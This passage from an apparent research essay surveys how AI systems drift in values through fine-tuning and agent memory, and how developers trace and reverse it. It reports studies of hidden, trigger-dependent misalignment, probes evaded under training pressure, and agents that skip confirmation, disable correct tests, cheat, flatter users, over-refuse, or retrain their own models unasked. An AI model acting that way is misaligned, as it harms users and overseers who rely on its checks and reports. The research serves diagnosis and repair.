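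This probably works, even though training on clean data often fails to remove poison, because the good examples directly counter the fault. An emergently misaligned model may answer almost any question maliciously, so training on almost any good answer makes that less likely. By contrast, a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and clean examples don't contain the trigger.

If that is right, further training should leave in place whatever the good examples didn't test. OpenAI's results hint at this. All the misaligned behaviors in a broader set declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The paper suggests that good data from a different field may mainly suppress the spread of the misalignment, while good data from the same field comes closer to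 reversing the original training.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But with a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, which made the context resemble the insecure code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

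The remaining 0.41% is real but small. It amounts to roughly ten answers, since the team asked three trained models eight questions 100 times each, and two of the questions accounted for most of the problem. Still, the result shows why OpenAI's figures can't establish a complete repair. Dubiński and colleagues note that in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had later been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

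Mixing good and bad data left much more of the bad behavior in place. In the table, the good data is ordinary assistant conversations, and the rates are averages over the same eight questions.

| Share of insecure code in the data | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. A simpler experiment shows how specific the trigger can be. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes. It then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

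A system that learns from live use normally gets its bad experiences mixed with many good ones, so drift that appears only in some contexts may be common. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot, for example, encouraged harmful plans only with users who rewarded it for doing so.

Developers sometimes try to prevent such spread with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem requested or acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer like Hitler when a question has a particular format. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format, while seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. But the method had largely tied the behavior to a phrase. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character",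 back in front of the question, the rate was close to 100%. Even when a prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, it gave the name fairly often.

### Subtracting a weight difference

A developer with the right checkpoints can also edit the weights without further training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Subtracting it weakens what the model learned:

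$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{now}} - \alpha\tau.$$

Immediately after a bad update, subtracting it with $\alpha = 1$ is the same as a rollback. Later, subtraction keeps more of what the model has since learned than a rollback does, but the right $\alpha$ changes. In the one-number model, only a quarter of the first lesson's push remains at the end, so the right $\alpha$ is 0.25. The developer also has to pick the right update, since subtraction hardly changed Liu and colleagues' partisan models unless it targeted the stage that had created the lean.

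If the developer doesn't know which update did the damage, they can construct a correction instead. *LSSF* (2026) describes fine-tuning a safe model on harmful requests with compliant answers, which takes only a small amount of data. The reverse of the resulting weight change points roughly from unsafe to safe, and the method adds the main part of it to the drifted model. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a control to isolate the wanted change. It trains one adapter on documents about a constitution (a statement of how the model should behave) and another on control documents, from identical starting values. The correction is

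$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K,$$

where $B_C A_C$ is the change from the first adapter and $B_K A_K$ the change from the second. Subtracting the control should cancel whatever the two sets of documents taught in common, such as their format. The result is itself an adapter, so a developer can scale it or detach it.

A correction made for one model may not fit another, though. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared the weight changes that made adapters for different subjects safe. These changes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.028. By comparison, an adapter and its own safety-trained version had a similarity of 0.207.

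Old corrections may also go out of date. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) studied small GPT-2 models that had forgotten one task while learning another. The weight changes that brought the old task back lay mostly outside the directions associated with the task itself, and directions saved before the forgetting captured less than 2% of those changes. This was a small experiment with two pairs of tasks, but it suggests that a task vector may be a poor guide to repairing a model that has kept learning since the vector was computed.

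### A model that edits weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5 27B with noise 200 times as large as the usual values. The damaged copy solved none of the 200 math problems in the test. The researchers told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It could run code on the copy's weights and test its edits, but it couldn't train the copy or read the original weights.

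The model compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median, and found one matrix where the largest weight was 1,397 times the median. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the math problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. On six sets of image problems that the model had not used in making the repair, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the original's. Capping only the matrix the model had identified as faulty would have worked better on math, restoring accuracy to 55.0%.

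This tests the repair of lost skill, not changed values, and the damage was unusually easy to locate. Drift from ordinary training consists of small changes spread over many weights, and none of them has to look abnormal. The editor was also undamaged, whereas a developer who asked a drifted model to repair itself would be relying on that model's drifted judgment.

Another of Fan and colleagues' experiments is closer to correcting a habit. The undamaged model often kept reasoning until it ran out of space. It measured how its activations differed between answers that finished and answers that didn't, then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices:

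$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W,$$

where $u$ is the direction. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. (A different edit raised it by 6.6 points.) Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves, so the method currently depends on having a capable editor.

### Telling removal from suppression

A repaired model may have lost the unwanted behavior or may only have stopped showing it. In a system that keeps learning, later updates can bring back behavior that was only suppressed. Kaleem cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning on related data restored knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

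Unlearning usually seems to suppress what a model learned rather than delete it. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They identified internal features associated with the class that the model should have forgotten, then strengthened those features while the model ran. With most of the methods, this let the model recognize the class again.

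Recovering an output does not by itself prove that a behavior was suppressed rather than erased. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that a recovered detector must also tell the cases where it should respond from those where it shouldn't. *When Safety Routing Breaks* concludes that fine-tuning had not erased what the model knew about safety, because starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate from 85.70% to 34.85% in one version of Llama and from 59.60% to 2.12% in another. But almost any language model will tend to continue an apology with a refusal, so the evidence would be stronger if the same opening had left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

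Kaleem designed an experiment to find out which tests of unlearning can be trusted. The models learned the birthplaces of invented people, then unlearned some of those birthplaces. For comparison, Kaleem trained models that had never seen those facts, and others that could only suppress them because the lower layers, which still encoded the facts, were frozen during unlearning. The table shows how well each test distinguished a model from one that never learned the facts. A value of 0.5 means the test couldn't tell them apart, and values near 0 or 1 mean it could. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the internal activations for the forgotten data in a random direction.

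| Test | Known suppression | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.52–0.55 | – | – |
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Speed of relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the forgotten answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

(The figures are for Qwen3-0.6B, except that the ranges for known suppression in relearning and for answer probability also cover GPT-2.)

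Asking the models questions could not reveal suppression, even where Kaleem had built it in. Probes could, but they suggested that NPO and RMU had removed the facts almost completely. Relearning contradicted that result, because after training on half of the forgotten facts, the NPO and RMU models improved on the other half more than a model that had never learned the facts. A probe detects information in one simple form, so an unlearning method can destroy that form and leave something else that makes relearning fast.

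The last row shows the overshoot that Georgiev and colleagues described. The unlearned models all gave the right city a much lower probability than a model that had never learned where the person was born. Part of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right answer for people the model had never learned about, but the effect was larger for the forgotten facts. The models were very small and the facts were simple, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

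Overcorrection in a model's values may be a similar sign. If a model trained out of flattery now criticizes good work, or a model whose refusals were restored now refuses harmless requests, it may have learned a new rule on top of the old habit. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's corrected Mistral model, which was overcautious, could be an example.

To test relearning in a deployed model, a developer could use a checkpoint from before the drift in place of Kaleem's untaught model. They would train copies of the checkpoint and the repaired model on a few examples of the old fault and see which learns it faster. Because the repaired model has also learned other things since the checkpoint, the developer should repeat the comparison with an unrelated habit to check whether it simply learns everything faster.

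Testing for drift in unfamiliar contexts depends on tracing the drift to its source. Dubiński and colleagues tried a coding prompt because they knew the bad data was code. A developer who doesn't know the source has to guess which contexts might bring the drift out.

Probes can help before anyone has found a context that reveals misalignment. In OpenAI's experiments, a feature associated with toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the standard questions showed no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the same misalignment test. Kaleem's results mean that a negative probe result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. A probe also becomes less reliable once training targets it. *Emergent Misalignment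 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts to penalize internal signs of misalignment or other traits during training. In one, the model became misaligned despite the penalty by the second pass through the data, and in the other, the model came to represent the trait in different directions.

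## Agents that learn by writing to memory

An agent with fixed weights can still learn by saving text in one session and reading it in later ones. This is the storage level that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. Tracing drift should be easier here because a developer can read, date and delete individual entries. But agents also write new memories based on old ones, so a bad lesson can remain after the entry that introduced it is deleted.

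### How agents turn experience into memory

The simplest memory is a transcript of past sessions. Most systems condense it into facts, summaries or skills (saved instructions or code for repeating a task). In Mem0, an open-source memory system described in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), one model call extracts facts from each pair of messages. A second compares each fact with similar stored ones and decides whether to add, update or delete an entry. Zep, another system, marks a contradicted fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so an investigator can still find it.

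Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents, stores memory as files with audit logs, and several agents can share a store, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. In May 2026 the company added "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganizes the memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). At one customer, the legal AI company Harvey, agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in the company's own tests. The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that each dreaming run reads an existing store and up to 100 sessions, then builds a new store and leaves the old one intact.

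### How stored experience changes behavior

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the saved strategies, about a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

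In a second experiment, seven models received hand-written records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models, including GPT-5, copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe.

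This comparison can't show whether the lessons in the memory caused the harm or whether any extra text would have done so. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes neutral memories as a control. Agents with biased memories used their tools badly in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories. The content of a memory therefore matters much more than its presence.

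Memories from harmless sessions can also cause problems later. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models write notes during such sessions and then gave them unrelated tasks. In one session, a user who wanted an old file deleted told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent might then note that this user never wants to confirm anything, and later change a payment without checking. Other notes came from sessions involving users who wanted kindness after a painful event, users hurt by uncritical feedback, and legitimate repairs of outdated software tests.

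| Later behavior | Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a high-stakes action without checking | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| Prefers the weaker of two poems when the user wrote it | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Changes a correct test so that it no longer detects a fault | Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 82.3% |
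| Cheats on coding tasks that can't be solved honestly | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Cheats on the same tasks | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Most of these are the larger effects. Notes raised Sonnet 4.6's cheating by only 4 percentage points, for example. The team also designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harm. But the pattern holds across several kinds of behavior, including both flattery and its opposite.

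The damage often happened when the model wrote the note. Sonnet 5 disabled correct tests in 82.3% of cases when given its own notes, but in only 0.8% when given the raw transcripts of the same sessions. A judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said. On tasks with many steps, though, transcripts sometimes led to as many unsafe actions as notes did. The judge's ratings also didn't consistently predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions, so reading the notes is not enough to find the dangerous ones.

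### Separating memory from a changing workload

An agent's behavior can also get worse because its work has changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on an Enron mailbox from the months before the energy company collapsed. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated as the emails became more sensitive, whether or not the agent had memory.

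The team therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the agent write anything new. They counted a violation only if the agent avoided it when run without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry. The violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, it reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old entries, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that kept only recent entries. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the team chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run.

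Shuffling the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but didn't remove the upward trend. For investigators, this is a helpful difference from weight training, where an example's effect can depend heavily on when it appeared.

Drift through memory can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By contrast, models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually.

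Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with hand-written records, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks the retrieved entries before the agent answers. It caught at least 97% of the violations in the two simulated offices, but also raised many false alarms.

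### Removing a memory and running the task again

The refund explanation rests on timing and a plausible story. A developer could test it by deleting the record of the refund from the round-60 memory and repeating the test requests. If a model had learned the same lesson in its weights, the equivalent test would require retraining it.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to find planted memories that mislead an agent. It restores the agent's saved state from just before an action, neutralizes one of the retrieved memories, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with a run in which that memory is unchanged. It does this three times for each memory and takes the majority result, so four retrieved memories require 12 altered runs plus the unaltered ones. In one of the paper's examples, a routine-looking memory had caused the problem, and the one that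 looked most suspicious was harmless.

Three repetitions are enough to detect a large effect but can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose a memory raises the chance of a bad action from 10% to 40%, and the runs are independent. One pair of runs then shows a bad action with the memory and none without it 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). At least two of three pairs show this pattern only about 30% of the time. If the memory had no effect and the agent acted badly 40% of the time anyway, the same majority would appear about 15% of the time. Fifty runs with the memory and fifty without would distinguish the two cases fairly well, and would still require no training.

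Pan and colleagues neutralize a memory by having a language model rewrite it, removing the suspected instruction but keeping the harmless facts. Deleting the whole entry is simpler, but the agent may then behave differently because it has lost information it needed.

An agent can't repeat every task a dozen times before acting, so the team trained a smaller model to predict the results. On the hardest of three benchmarks, the model's best precision-recall score was 0.24, compared with 0.04 for random guessing. An investigator working after the fact has time to rerun the tasks and should do that rather than rely on the model's predictions.

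### An experience, a summary and a skill

A made-up version of the refund case shows what this test can miss. On Monday, a customer-service agent grants an unreasonable refund, gets a five-star rating and saves a record of the conversation (A). On Friday, it summarizes the week's ten conversations and notes that customers are happiest when refunds come quickly (B). The following week, it turns the summary into a saved procedure for offering a refund in the first reply (C).

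If the developer deletes A, the agent still has B and C and keeps offering refunds. A rerun without A would therefore show little change, and the developer might wrongly conclude that Monday's conversation was harmless. Deleting an entry tests only its current effect, so testing the effect of the original experience requires removing everything the agent derived from it.

Experiments confirm that information can stay in use after its source is deleted or corrected. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting only the stored record changed nothing, because the information survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained in use.

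To find all three entries, the developer needs a provenance record like this one:

| Entry | Written | What the model saw when it wrote the entry |
|---|---|---|
| A: conversation | Monday | the customer's messages and rating |
| B: summary | Friday | A and nine other conversations |
| C: procedure | the next Wednesday | B and the refund policy |

The search starts with A, finds every entry that lists A, then every entry that lists one of those, and continues until it finds nothing new. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes keeping provenance for every message so that a deletion can reach everything derived from it. To rebuild an entry, the developer would also need the model version and prompt that produced it. With a log of the tasks that used each entry, the developer could identify which customers the habit had affected.

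The third column has to include everything the model saw, even text it doesn't seem to have used. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) explains that a record of only the sources that look most relevant can miss one from which the model copied a detail. If the record is complete and the original messages are independent of one another, anything outside the list of descendants is free of the deleted source's influence.

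This condition may fail in a live product. Customers who hear about the easy refunds may start asking for them, and their conversations would enter the memory with no recorded link to A. The replayed training logs that Rege analyzed also miss this kind of indirect influence.

Recording everything also means deleting more. If an entry drew on $f$ messages and the developer removes a random share $p$ of all messages, the entry survives with a probability of about

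$$(1-p)^f.$$

With $p$ = 1%, an entry based on four messages has about a 4% chance of being lost, while one based on 130 has a 73% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured similar losses. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the derived memories when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarized whole sessions and could also read earlier summaries. Memories written from small groups also led to better answers. By the same reasoning, if dreaming reads 100 sessions together, one bad session makes the whole new store suspect.

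### Restoring a snapshot or deleting selected entries

Suppose the agent has saved 200 other entries since Monday. Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory removes A, B and C and needs no provenance record, but it also removes the other 200. Deleting only the three affected entries keeps the rest, but works only if the provenance record is complete. Summary B also contained lessons from nine ordinary conversations, so the developer would want to rewrite it from those.

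*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a gentler approach that counts each derived entry's sources and separates entries that depend only on deleted memories from those that also have other sources. This preserves useful summaries. But B has nine other sources, so a system that kept B for that reason would also keep its lesson about refunds unless someone rewrote the entry.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues' method, MemoRepair, first takes every affected entry out of use, then rebuilds what it can. No affected entry remains in use, but this follows from the design and their assumption that provenance records are complete. When a bad source was deleted, the method restored 22.4% of the potentially repairable entries on a benchmark of tool use and 5.1% on one of long-term memory. Replacing the source instead raised these figures to 45.1% and 33.1%. Trying to rebuild everything restored only slightly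 more, so selective deletion can also lose a lot of what the agent had learned.

When rebuilding is possible, it can take little computation. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, replaying only the affected steps gave the same result as resetting the agent and starting over, but required 133 tokens of new computation instead of 1,235.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. Users can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the software searches short descriptions of past versions to find the right one. The researchers tested whether, after restoring that version, the agent answered questions and summarized its history as if the later events had never happened. It did so substantially better than agents that relied on prompts or retrieval alone.

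Commercial tools offer more limited ways to undo changes to memory. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI can restore earlier versions of individual memories, while Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a single session. OpenAI's software for building agents can remove recent items from a conversation. ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that information must be deleted separately from memory, chat history, files and connected apps. Its survey found little public information about how deployed assistants track derived memories or roll them back.

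Neither kind of repair recovers refunds the agent has already paid. The agent may also relearn the habit if customers still give high ratings for refunds, just as a restored version of Composer would probably have relearned its tricks under the same reward.

### Where tracing gets harder

Some memory entries cause harm only in combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a case in which individually benign experiences gain "joint authority". Checking each entry separately would miss such a combination. Rerunning the agent with one entry removed can reveal it if the harm depends on every entry, but if several entries are redundant, removing one may change little, as with the two identical lessons in the one-number model. A memory with 100 entries has 4,950 pairs to test, so it makes sense to start by removing larger groups, such as all the entries from one week.

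A summary can also create an error that none of its sources contains. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, two accurate emails gave one employee's severance payment as £15,000 and another's as £25,000. The agent summarized these as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarizing can gradually change the strength of a stored preference, for example from "usually prefers short answers" to "always wants short answers". Developers can detect the change by comparing each summary with the original conversations, but only if they have kept them.

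When several agents share a memory store, deleting an entry corrects all of them at once, unless some have already written their own notes based on it. In that case, the provenance record has to track entries from one agent's memory to another's.

Value drift is harder to trace and reverse when people can't read an agent's memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can check what an agent has retained if the agent stores it as text. A developer could still delete an unreadable entry and rerun the task, but not if the system kept everything it had learned in one block of numbers. An agent may also change its weights. In a September 2026 experiment described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, without being asked, agents retrained the models they maintained. Developers' own training records would not include such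 a change.
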